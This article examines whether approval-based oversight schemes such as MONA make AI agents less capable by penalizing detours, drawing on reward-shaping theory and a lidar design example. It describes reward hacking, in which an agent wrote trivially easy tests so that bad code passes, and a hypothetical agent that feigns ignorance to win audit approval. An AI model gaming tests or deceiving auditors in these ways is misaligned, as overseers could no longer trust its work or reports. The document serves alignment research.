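# Does approval-based oversight make AI systems less capable by penalizing exploration?

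## Approval, progress scores and deceptive objectives

Approval-based oversight is a way of training and steering AI systems in which an overseer judges each step a system proposes before anyone has seen its results, and the system learns from that judgement. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. Supporters worry that a system that learns from final results alone will find ways to produce results that look good but aren't. People have also worried from the start that an overseer who rewards only visible progress may train systems not to do the indirect work that hard problems sometimes need.

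In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) discusses an AI agent whose task is to make automobile lidar less expensive. Lidar measures distances with laser light, and some self-driving cars use it to map their surroundings. Suppose the agent spends a week on sensible work such as collecting the prices of parts and comparing published designs. It then spends a day on service manuals for old CD players and ends with no new design or cheaper part, only notes on how the players kept a cheap lens aligned with a laser. An overseer has to score that day before finding out whether the notes are worthless or a way to get rid of an expensive mount. A low score would be reasonable given the log, but if days like this keep getting low scores, the agent will stop exploring in this way.

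### Policies, rewards and steps

In this literature, an *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. If the agent runs on a language model, the model's numerical weights determine its policy. A *reward* is a number that the training setup assigns to what the agent has done. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts many times, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions associated with high reward more likely.

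Rewards that arrive late can also change how the agent acts early. How far back they reach depends on the *optimization horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count when training adjusts the present one. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the whole task. At step $i$ it pushes the policy toward whatever maximizes the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T,$$

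where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. *Myopic optimization* is training with a horizon of one step. Only $r_i$ is left, which comes to the same thing as setting $\gamma$ to zero.

Suppose the CD-player notes lead, twelve days later, to a cheaper lens mount and a large reward. With the full horizon, some of that reward is credited to the day with the manuals, so the agent learns to have more such days. With a horizon of one step, only the day's own score affects whether the agent learns to repeat it.

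A *step* is the unit of work that gets one score, such as a message, a command, a proposed action or, in the lidar case, a day. The size of a step matters because an overseer who scores whole days may never notice an unproductive hour, while one who scores every command can mark the agent down each time it opens another manual.

The *overseer* supplies the judgements and can be a person, a model, or a person helped by models. *Approval* is the score the overseer gives a proposed step before seeing its consequences. A *progress score* is one kind of approval, based on how much closer the step appears to bring the stated goal. The CD-player day would get a poor progress score.

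A *detour* is one or more steps that look like no progress, or like a setback, but lead to a better result. *Off-goal exploration* is the broader term for any activity that does not visibly serve the stated goal, whether it proves useful, idle or harmful. On the evening of the day with the manuals, the overseer can see that the agent has been exploring off-goal, but nobody knows yet whether the day was a detour.

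Developers can score a system's work at the end of a task or along the way. *Outcome supervision* trains a system on a score for the final result, here the finished lidar unit and its price. *Process supervision* trains it on scores for individual steps. With language models, the step scores can come from a *process reward model*, a second model that developers train to grade the steps of the first one's reasoning.

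### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the basic idea in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. He describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead does whatever it expects to bring about some outcome. Christiano also argues that the two kinds of agent fail differently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes half-hearted and Hugh soon notices, whereas a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem.

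Christiano also saw that relying on approval could limit an agent's ability. He wrote that an agent that plays chess should make moves that are actually good, rather than moves that Hugh, its overseer, thinks are good. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits his decisions. Christiano's answer is that most of the rating is hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he had far more time than he can spare, with powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight to help him. Arthur can do this even for decisions much too small for a person to consider. One approval-directed agent can also help Hugh oversee its more powerful successor. Still, the first open concern Christiano listed was whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, or whether it needs an extremely powerful overseer,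 though he called himself "cautiously optimistic".

Ought, a research organization, later turned the idea into a programme for machine learning. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun place systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Developers of process-based systems break a task into parts that humans understand and directly supervise the reasoning steps, while developers of outcome-based systems optimize them end to end for final results. In their example, an outcome-based business adviser trains on business returns and learns decisions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools.

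Ought had two reasons for preferring process. First, some tasks have no outcomes to train on, or none that arrive in time, as with a thirty-year forecast. Second, a sufficiently capable system trained on an outcome measure will end up gaming it. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better by any single metric, and it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

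Holden Karnofsky proposed a variant that drops one of Ought's central requirements, that people be able to follow the reasoning. In Byrnes's reconstruction, the agent thinks for perhaps five hours in a closed environment, without internet access or human contact, and then proposes a real-world step, such as sending a particular email. In a small fraction of cases, auditors freeze the run and judge the proposal without carrying it out. The training update applies only to what the agent did since its previous step, so rewards never propagate back through a chain of real actions and their consequences.

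Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave a scheme of this kind a formal definition and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step earns

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how far the step improves future prospects. Training maximizes this sum for the present step and ignores every later one. Any foresight in the reward therefore has to come from the overseer, and the overseer must not base the estimate on what the step actually brought about. Christiano's hypothetical Hugh could use hindsight; an overseer in MONA may not.

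Approval-based oversight is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns high reward but that the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues concentrate on hacks that require at least two steps, with no single step enough on its own. In one of their set-ups, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which a bad program could pass. Process supervision does not remove this incentive if developers score every step but then use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the total score, because an early step is still reinforced by the later rewards it makes possible.

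A good detour and a multi-step reward hack both include an early step that earns little reward itself but leads to more reward later. Myopic optimization keeps the agent from learning such steps from the later reward, so only the overseer's approval can teach it the useful ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that performance would not suffer if the overseer had ideal foresight. With a real overseer, they expect that performance may suffer because the agent will fail to learn incomprehensible strategies, including some that are very good as well as those that are harmful. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could probably still detect and patch those systems' reward hacks.

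### Deceptive objectives

The idea that a measure of progress can keep a search from its goal predates these proposals. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them to make the next generation. A *fitness function* determines which are better, normally by measuring progress toward an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that such a function may prevent the search from reaching that objective. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives their informal definition of a deceptive objective function as one that misleads a search "by actively pointing the wrong way."

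For example, suppose a robot in a small maze stands two metres south of its goal. Halfway between them runs a long wall, and the only gap in it is six metres to the west. The score is the straight-line distance to the goal, and lower is better. If the robot accepts only moves that improve its score, it walks one metre north, meets the wall and stays there. It could reach the goal by first walking six metres west, but that would leave it about 6.3 metres from the goal, more than three times as far as at the start. It would then walk two metres north through the gap and six metres east to the goal. The score would improve substantially only during the last six metres of this fourteen-metre walk.

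A *deceptive objective* is a measure that, when pursued, leads a search away from the result it is meant to reach. The gap in the wall is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. In Lehman and Stanley's version of the maze, the search evolves a neural network to drive the robot instead of planning a path. The stepping stones are networks whose robots may finish further from the goal than those of competing networks. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* describes how selection by distance discards intermediate solutions from which a successful one could have descended.

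Distance would be an excellent score in an empty room. It is deceptive only because of this wall, so nobody can tell whether a measure is deceptive by inspecting the measure alone. For lidar, the corresponding score might be the estimated cost of the current design. That estimate does not change on the day the agent spends with the manuals, and it may rise if the agent later tries an unfamiliar mount and has to redesign the housing around it.

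The deceptive objective in the maze involves no lying. Alignment researchers also call an AI system deceptive when it gives people false beliefs. Byrnes gives an example from the same lidar project, in which the agent proposes to buy the American national standard on laser safety for $225 because, it says, it is uncertain how to calculate a legal limit for certain laser pulses. The agent may already know the answer. Training rewards proposals that score well in an audit, and a false admission of ignorance could score well. In that case the agent would be deceiving its auditor however good the progress measure was, while an entirely honest agent can still get stuck behind the wall in the maze.

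### The competitiveness cost

If stepwise approval does prevent detours, the loss of capability matters most when someone else is free to take them. Byrnes defines this loss by comparing two teams. Team A's chief executive requires process-based supervision, while Team B's lets the team do whatever produces the most powerful AI possible. Byrnes calls Team B's resulting advantage in power, if any, the alignment tax. It is also called the *competitiveness cost*, meaning the capability that a developer loses by using a safer method instead of the best available alternative.

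Team B can use any method, including Team A's. Showing that stepwise approval beats one rival method therefore wouldn't show that the tax is zero, because Team B would switch to another. Byrnes allowed that the tax on the systems of 2023 might have been zero or even negative. Strictly, the tax can't be negative if Team B can copy Team A, so a negative figure must mean that the usual methods were worse than the safer one. He expected a very high tax for much more capable systems, mostly because of what an auditor can't know from looking at one step.

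Christiano described the dilemma from the overseer's side in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. An overseer who always refuses permanently gives up many things the AI could do.

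Lost reward is a poor measure of lost capability, because it reflects lost capability only to the extent that the reward measured what people wanted. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained with MONA will earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way almost by definition, because the ordinary method maximizes total reward and MONA doesn't. In their programming experiment, the MONA agent earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate tests not used in training.

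### What "unsupervised" can mean

People who expect overseen systems to fall behind sometimes say that "unsupervised" ones will overtake them. Machine-learning textbooks use that word for learning from data without labels, which is a separate issue from oversight. People in this debate may apply the same word to systems that have little in common.

Ought's example of training on outcomes is MuZero, a reinforcement-learning program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. No person tells MuZero which moves look promising, but it has a fixed goal and a score that shows clearly who won.

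Approval-based oversight also doesn't require a human to judge the system's steps, because the overseer may be a model. In the programming experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, a language model graded the agent's tests for validity and correctness. A model overseer may still reward apparent progress. If it grades by progress toward the goal, it could mark down the day with the CD-player manuals just as a tired engineer would.

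*Open-ended search* keeps producing new and varied results without one fixed goal. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search removes the objective from the scoring and rewards behaviour only for being new. They report that it outperformed objective-based search on a maze task and a walking task. According to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), classical accounts of alignment assume an explicit, human-designed objective, and open-ended systems depart from that assumption, giving up control for the sake of creativity. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) leaves open whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe.

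Evidence about one of these systems does not carry over to the others. MuZero's record is evidence about learning from clear outcomes, but it can't show that dropping the goal helps, because MuZero has a goal. Novelty search does drop the goal, but beating a distance score doesn't show how it would perform against an overseer who can see the gap in the wall.

### The argument in four premises

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book about human ambitions as well as algorithms, give the worry its most general form. Measuring everything against its contribution to some objective, they write, "robs us of the chance for playful discovery". Applied to the training of AI systems, the worry needs four premises:

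1. Overseers score steps by apparent progress toward the stated goal.
2. Some valuable results can be reached only by detours.
3. Systems that train on such scores avoid detours.
4. Systems without such scores find detours often enough to be more capable overall.

If all of them hold, approval-based oversight carries a competitiveness cost, and penalizing exploration is the reason.

The definition of approval doesn't require overseers to penalize exploration, even if they do so in practice. Christiano wanted Hugh, the overseer, to give higher ratings to actions he expected to have better consequences. Those could include spending a day with CD-player manuals if Hugh saw the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to construct approval. In the most restrictive, the overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them make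 progress toward the goal. In a looser version, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be, assuming the agent continues from there. They also consider having a stronger forecaster make the prediction, such as a prediction market or a research team. How much these overseers would penalize a detour depends on what they can foresee.

The maze shows that at least one problem has results that can be reached only by a detour, but the argument needs such cases to be common enough to matter among the problems people care about. The argument also assumes that agents learn to avoid detours, which depends on the optimization horizon and the size of a step. Under the full horizon, a large later reward can make up for a poor score today. Under myopic optimization it can't, although an agent that gets one score for five hours of thought may still explore a good deal within those hours.

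The last premise compares overall results, so it has to count both the useful detours that a freely searching system finds and the off-goal exploration that comes to nothing or does harm. The comparison also has to specify the alternative to approval-based oversight, because the result may differ between a system that learns from outcomes and one with no goal at all. Since the premises can hold for some tasks and fail for others, the loss of capability may be large in one kind of work and close to zero in another.

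## When a score for apparent progress blocks a detour

The third premise is that systems trained on progress scores avoid detours. Whether they do depends largely on how many of those scores training uses to adjust each step.

Suppose the lidar agent's overseer rates the current design from 0 to 10 by how close it looks to a cheap working unit, and the agent's reward for each step is the change in that rating. The starting design rates 5. On the direct route, the agent finds a cheaper laser, which raises the rating to 6, then a lighter housing, which raises it to 7, and then has nothing left to trim. On the detour, the agent first tries an unfamiliar lens mount. It doesn't fit, so the rating falls to 4. The agent then takes the housing apart to make room, and the rating falls to 3. With the mount in place, the unit no longer needs its most expensive part, and the rating jumps to 10.

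The rewards are +1 and +1 on the direct route, and −1, −1 and +7 on the detour. Which route looks better depends on how many of them the learner adds up:

| Optimization horizon | Direct route | Detour | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | +1 | −1 | Direct |
| Two steps | +2 | −2 | Direct |
| Whole task | +2 | +5 | Detour |

A one-step learner never takes the detour. A two-step learner doesn't either, and for it the direct route scores higher by an even wider margin, because it counts a second setback but not the eventual gain. To take the detour, a learner needs a horizon that runs from the first odd-looking step to the step that brings the gain, which here is three steps.

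Discounting can hide the payoff too, even from a learner that counts the whole task. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the detour wins if

$$-1 - \gamma + 7\gamma^2 > 1 + \gamma,$$

which holds only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.70. Slower detours need more patience. If the payoff came on the tenth step, with the rating stuck at 3 in the meantime, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.94.

A lidar unit in pieces does look further from completion than one with a slightly cheaper laser, so the overseer in this example isn't being careless. It rates the unit as it is now and cannot see what the third step will produce.

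### Why the ratings cancel over a whole task

The full-horizon learner takes the detour because of a general result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to a task to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. The overseer's rating of each design is such a function. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

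$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Now add up these rewards along a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, discounting as usual:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This amount is the same for every path from the same start, so the extra rewards cannot change how the paths rank.

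In the lidar example, suppose the task's own reward is the real quality of the finished design, 7 on the direct route and 10 on the detour, and the potential is the overseer's rating of each unfinished design. Without discounting, the step rewards are the same as before. For instance, the last step of the detour earns 10 for the finished design and loses the 3 of the design it replaces, which gives +7. If the overseer had rated the dismantled unit 1 instead of 3, the detour's rewards would be −1, −3 and +9, which still add up to +5. A learner that adds up all the rewards therefore ranks the two routes the same way, however badly the overseer misjudges the intermediate designs.

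The result holds only if the discount factor in the formula is the one the learner uses. With plain differences in rating, as in the first calculation, the detour starts to win at a discount factor of about 0.696. With the formula's extra $\gamma$, it wins above exactly 0.7, the same threshold as when the overseer gives no ratings and the agent is rewarded only for the finished design. The gap is tiny here, but without the extra $\gamma$ the exact guarantee no longer holds. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, adds a condition for tasks without discounting: the task must end in a state that the agent can't leave, and this state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the term $\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the overseer's opinion of the end state becomes part of what the agent tries to maximize.

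The formula also requires the overseer to deduct as much for a setback as they gave for the corresponding advance. This prevents an agent from earning reward by repeatedly advancing and retreating, though it may seem harsh on detours. Klassen recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses 1 point and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward followed by a move back then nets +1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever instead of collecting the 100 points at the goal. If a move back also loses 3, the pair nets −2.

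An overseer who wants to encourage detours therefore can't just stop penalizing setbacks and keep rewarding advances, because that would reward the agent for breaking the lidar unit and repairing it again. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original rewards, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task. People who give rewards by feel may not satisfy the formula, since it requires them to remember what they gave earlier.

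### What a one-step horizon does to the guarantee

The agent loses 1 point on the first unusual step and regains it only on the third step. With a horizon of one step, the agent doesn't count that later gain when deciding whether to accept the loss.

A one-step learner in state $s$ scores each available move by $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $r$ is the task's own reward. The last term is the same for every move, so it doesn't affect the choice. When the available moves earn equal immediate rewards, the learner therefore picks the one that leads to the highest-rated state, even though the ratings have no effect on which route is best over the full horizon.

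Farquhar and colleagues rightly describe the approval in MONA as a kind of reward shaping, but the shaping theorem does not protect MONA's agents from a mistaken overseer. The short horizon removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks, but it also prevents later rewards from correcting the overseer's misjudgment of a detour.

One-step training doesn't block a detour if the overseer can see its point. An overseer who foresaw the payoff of the lens mount would rate the awkward half-finished design close to 10, and the one-step learner would choose it. The third premise therefore holds for myopic training only if the score measures *apparent* progress.

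A one-step learner can also learn the end of a detour without learning its beginning. If the unit is already dismantled, the learner gets +7 for finishing the job and learns to do so. A developer could teach it this last step by sometimes starting it from half-finished designs, but it would still never choose to dismantle a working unit.

### Horizons between one step and the whole task

Developers don't have to choose between the two extremes. Farquhar and colleagues define an intermediate method, *M-step myopia*, in which training chooses the policy that maximizes

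$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^I_i + \gamma r^I_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^M r^I_{i+M}\big] + r^A_{i+M+1}.$$

The subscripts number the steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen. The first term adds up the immediate rewards for the present step and the next $M$ steps. The second is the overseer's approval at the point where the sum stops, which stands in for everything after it. The lidar detour needs a three-step horizon, which means $M = 2$ because the sum includes the present step.

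Discounting also shortens a horizon, but gradually, so a large enough reward in the distant future can still affect the present step. M-step myopia gives nearby rewards full or nearly full weight and leaves rewards past the cut-off out of the objective. Farquhar and colleagues prefer this for safety, since the agent isn't optimized for anything beyond the cut-off. But it also means that if a detour pays off even one step past the cut-off, the payoff doesn't count, however large it is.

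Farquhar and colleagues point out that with a horizon of more than one step, rewards past the cut-off can still influence a decision indirectly, because they shape what the agent has learned to do later. In the lidar example, learning to finish the detour makes its first step look worse to the two-step learner. Once the learner has tried the new mount, the +7 is two steps ahead and within its horizon, so it learns to take the housing apart. When it considers the mount from the starting design, it now expects to take the housing apart next, so the two steps add up to −2. If it expected to stop after trying the mount, the sum would be only −1.

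Lengthening a learner's horizon can make its results worse, as an example from Farquhar and colleagues shows. An agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, and the task ends three steps later. A one-step learner takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, while a two-step learner takes the lower path and earns −91. Rewards of +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower would produce these totals. With these rewards, the upper path is ahead after one step, the lower path is ahead by 9 to −9 after two, and the upper path is ahead again after three.

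The one-step learner was lucky, since its training didn't take the +100 into account. Only optimizing perfectly over the whole task is guaranteed to earn at least as much as optimizing over any part of it. As a rule of thumb, Farquhar and colleagues still expect longer horizons to produce more capable systems with more room for multi-step reward hacking. Both tended to increase together in Camera Dropbox, their small grid-world experiment. But extending the horizon from one step to two may not recover any detours, and could lose some of the good results that the shorter horizon reached by accident.

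Larger steps can have the same effect as a longer horizon. If the overseer scored the mount, the housing and the finished unit as a single step, a one-step learner would compare +5 with +2 and take the detour. But a large step can also contain a reward hack, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately.

### The detour also has to be tried

So far we have compared routes as if the learner already knew the reward for each one. A real learner has to try a route to find out its reward, so training can fail to produce a policy that is optimal under the reward because the agent never tries it.

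Suppose an untrained agent chooses each of the two odd steps 10% of the time, and always takes the rewarding third step once it gets there. It completes the detour in $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of its attempts, so a batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including the payoff at least once. If early training cuts the probability of each odd step to 3%, the agent completes the detour about once in 1,100 attempts, and the chance of seeing the payoff in a batch of 100 falls to about 9%.

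Early training may well do this even when every reward up to the end of the task counts. Suppose an agent that tries the new mount and then gives up finishes with a total of −1. At first, nine out of ten attempts that begin with the mount end this way, and the tenth earns +5. The average is −0.4, while the direct route reliably earns +2. Policy-gradient methods, the family that Farquhar and colleagues used for their language-model agents, score a step roughly by how well the agent does on average after taking it, so they will tend to make the mount less likely. In this example the mount becomes the better first step only when the agent follows it with the second odd step more than half the time, and an agent that is learning to avoid the mount gets little practice at the second step.

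Other algorithms are less affected by this averaging. *Q-learning* estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, called a Q-value, assuming the agent then keeps choosing the action with the highest current estimate. A single success can therefore start to raise the estimates for the steps before it, but the learner still has to reach that first success.

How soon a learner finds the optimal policy depends partly on the overseer's ratings, even though they don't affect which policy is optimal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential $\Phi$, while the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its initial estimates for each state $s$. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, and under almost all of the usual rules for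 choosing actions, they have the same probability of taking any given action next. A progress score used as the potential therefore works as an initial guess about how good each state is, which later experience can correct.

In the lidar example, the learner's initial estimate for either first step is 5, the rating of the starting design. Once it has tried both, its estimates move toward 6 for the cheaper laser and 4 for the mount, while the true values are 7 and 10. The learner can still correct these estimates, but until it reaches the mount's payoff, they steer it toward the cheaper laser.

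Wiewiora draws on earlier results to describe how much bad initial value estimates can slow learning. An agent that has to reach a goal must find it at least once before it can learn the best way there. If the initial estimates are below the true values, the time this takes may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but it grows only polynomially if the estimates are optimistic and actions have predictable effects, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates experience hasn't yet lowered. A progress score gives low values to half-finished detours, so it makes the estimates pessimistic where the agent most needs to explore.

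The same reasoning shows how a score can help. Klassen describes two of the experiments by Ng and colleagues. In one, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner, and the potential is an estimate of the number of moves left. In the other, the agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depends on how many flags it has. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. In the second experiment, walking to the next flag may well take the agent away from the goal, but the potential gives credit for reaching the flag because the designers knew which flags the agent needed.

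### A short horizon with an inaccurate guide

Using long horizons everywhere to protect detours would mean accepting reward hacks and collecting more training samples. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) note in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that the number of samples a learner needs can grow with the square of the horizon or faster. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, needed more than 100 million samples to learn a game of roughly 5,000 steps. With a shorter horizon and a good guide, a system might make more progress on the same number of samples.

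Their method, HuRL, uses a *heuristic* $h$, a guess at the long-term value of each state, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far the learner relies on its own experience of later rewards. It replaces the reward and the discount factor with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma.$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the heuristic has no effect and the learner faces the original task. When $\lambda = 0$, the learner considers only the present reward and the heuristic's value for the next state. This is very close to MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the formal similarity, although HuRL is meant to speed up learning. HuRL also evaluates the state the agent reached, which an overseer in MONA may not do.

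Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between a learned policy and the best possible one is the sum of two terms. They call the first *regret*: the agent may not have fully solved the simplified task. A shorter horizon makes this term easier to reduce, because the simplified task needs less experience. The second is *bias*: even a perfect solution to the simplified task may be a poor solution to the real one. It shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If the heuristic is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, apart from a constant added to all its values, then

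$$\text{Bias} \le \frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about $30\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $100\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 0$. These are worst cases, and an actual guide may do far less damage. But a learner with a one-step horizon uses the guide at every step, so small errors can add up.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten positions. The agent starts at the third, with a small reward of 0.1 close by on the left. Going right is better in the long run, but it includes a penalty of 0.2 before the reward. With no guide and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent goes left. Cheng and colleagues then try two guides. The first gives each position the value that this short-sighted agent would get from it, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it fails to produce the best policy. The second uses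 the value that an agent moving at random would get. From the starting position, the random agent does even worse than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the row in the same pattern as the true ones, and an agent with this guide learns to go right even with a short horizon.

A guide therefore has to put the states in roughly the right order, but it doesn't have to come from someone who is good at the task. The bad guide fails because it scores each position as if the agent will keep avoiding the step that sets it back. An overseer would make the same mistake if they scored the lens mount as if the agent will give up on it.

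Cheng and colleagues also identify a type of heuristic whose mistakes are easier to contain, which they call *improvable*. In every state, at least one action yields a reward and next state whose combined value is at least as high as the heuristic's value for the current state. The bias then depends only on how far the heuristic undervalues states along the best route, so an improvable heuristic can undervalue other states without adding bias. For the lidar agent, the ratings that matter are the 4 and the 3 that the overseer gives to designs on the way to a 10.

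In simulated robot control, HuRL did well with a heuristic that amounts to a progress score. A robot arm had to reach a target, with a reward of −1 at every step until it got there. The heuristic was based mainly on the distance between the arm and the target. The ordinary algorithm struggled to learn the task, with or without potential-based shaping from the same distances. HuRL reached the best performance much faster. Distance was a useful measure here, with nothing like the maze's wall to make it misleading. HuRL was also usually faster in four other tasks with heuristics learned from data, though in one of them it may have settled on a worse solution than it could have found.

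Those experiments provide little evidence about a horizon of one step. Cheng and colleagues examined $\lambda$ most closely on a simulated hopping robot, where the best setting was about 0.95. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, rewards some 17 steps ahead would still carry noticeable weight. HuRL also normally relies less on its heuristic over time, raising $\lambda$ toward 1 as the agent gathers experience. A misleading heuristic can therefore slow early training but won't determine what the agent finally learns. MONA can't do the same without giving up its purpose, because a longer horizon would bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking along with the detours.

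## How much foresight the overseer must supply

MONA scores an action $a$ in state $s$ by $r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. An agent trained on this score alone may still plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a language model, which learns to predict a small piece of text at a time and still writes coherent paragraphs. But MONA rewards a multi-step plan only if the approval reflects where the plan is going, so the agent's results depend on how far ahead the overseer can see.

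### Perfect foresight and expert foresight

Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$ onward, and $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy. Suppose the overseer knows how well $\pi^*$ would do from every state, and approves each action by the value of the state $s'$ that it leads to:

$$r^A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi^*}(s')\big].$$

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then produces an optimal policy. We can see why by working backward from the last step, where there is no future to consider and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. On the step before, approval equals what a perfect last step will earn. Since the agent will take a perfect last step, the action with the highest score is also the best action. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

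An overseer like this would have the lidar agent read the CD-player manuals on exactly the days when doing so is worth the time. But they would already have to know how much reward the best policy can get from any point in the project, and working that out is most of what makes the project hard. Farquhar and colleagues present the result as an existence proof that MONA can find an optimal policy if the approval is good enough.

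Approval can be somewhat wrong without doing harm. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal one, the agent picks an action at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best, so it loses at most $2\varepsilon T$ over $T$ steps. It loses nothing if the best action always beats the others by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the lidar example, the unfamiliar mount leads to a design worth 10 and the cheaper laser to one worth 7. An overseer could misjudge each of them by almost 1.5 and the agent would still choose the mount. An overseer who gives the mount a 4 because the unit now looks worse is off by 6.

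The other result of Farquhar and colleagues asks for less. The overseer scores each action by how well some expert, with policy $\pi$, would do after it:

$$r^A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s')\big].$$

The expert could be the overseer, and doesn't have to be optimal. The agent trained on this approval does at least as well as the expert from every state. If it takes its top-scoring action $a_0$ and then lets the expert take over, it earns at least what the expert would have earned alone, since the expert's own action was one of the options. The same holds if the agent also chooses the next action, $a_1$, and so on:

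$$V_\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r^I(s_0,a_0) + V_\pi(s_1)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r^I(s_0,a_0) + r^I(s_1,a_1) + V_\pi(s_2)\big] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; V_{\text{MONA}}(s_0).$$

Imitation learning, in which an agent copies the expert, can at best match $V_\pi$. MONA can do better, but Farquhar and colleagues describe it as only a "1-step improvement" over the expert, because each action is scored as if the expert will take every action after it.

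Suppose the lidar agent is rewarded only for the quality of the unit it delivers. The expert, an engineer, would take the direct route and deliver a unit of quality 7. If given a unit with the odd mount already fitted, the engineer would give up and deliver it as it is, at quality 4. If given a unit with the odd mount fitted and the housing apart, the engineer would see how to finish it and deliver it at quality 10.

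| Starting point | Expert delivers | MONA agent delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 7 | 7 |
| Odd mount fitted | 4 | 10 |
| Housing apart | 10 | 10 |

The agent easily beats the expert from the middle position. Taking the housing apart scores 10 there, because the expert could finish the job afterwards. But fitting the mount scores only 4 from the original design, because the expert would then give up. The agent therefore takes the cheaper laser instead and never reaches the middle position.

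The overseer could fix this by basing the scores in the next round of training on the agent's new abilities. The mount would now score 10, and the agent would take the detour from the start. Alternating between scoring the current policy and improving on it is a standard way to reach an optimal policy. But the overseer would have to know that the agent succeeds where the expert gives up, either by predicting it or by watching it happen. An overseer who watches is no longer giving approval before the consequences.

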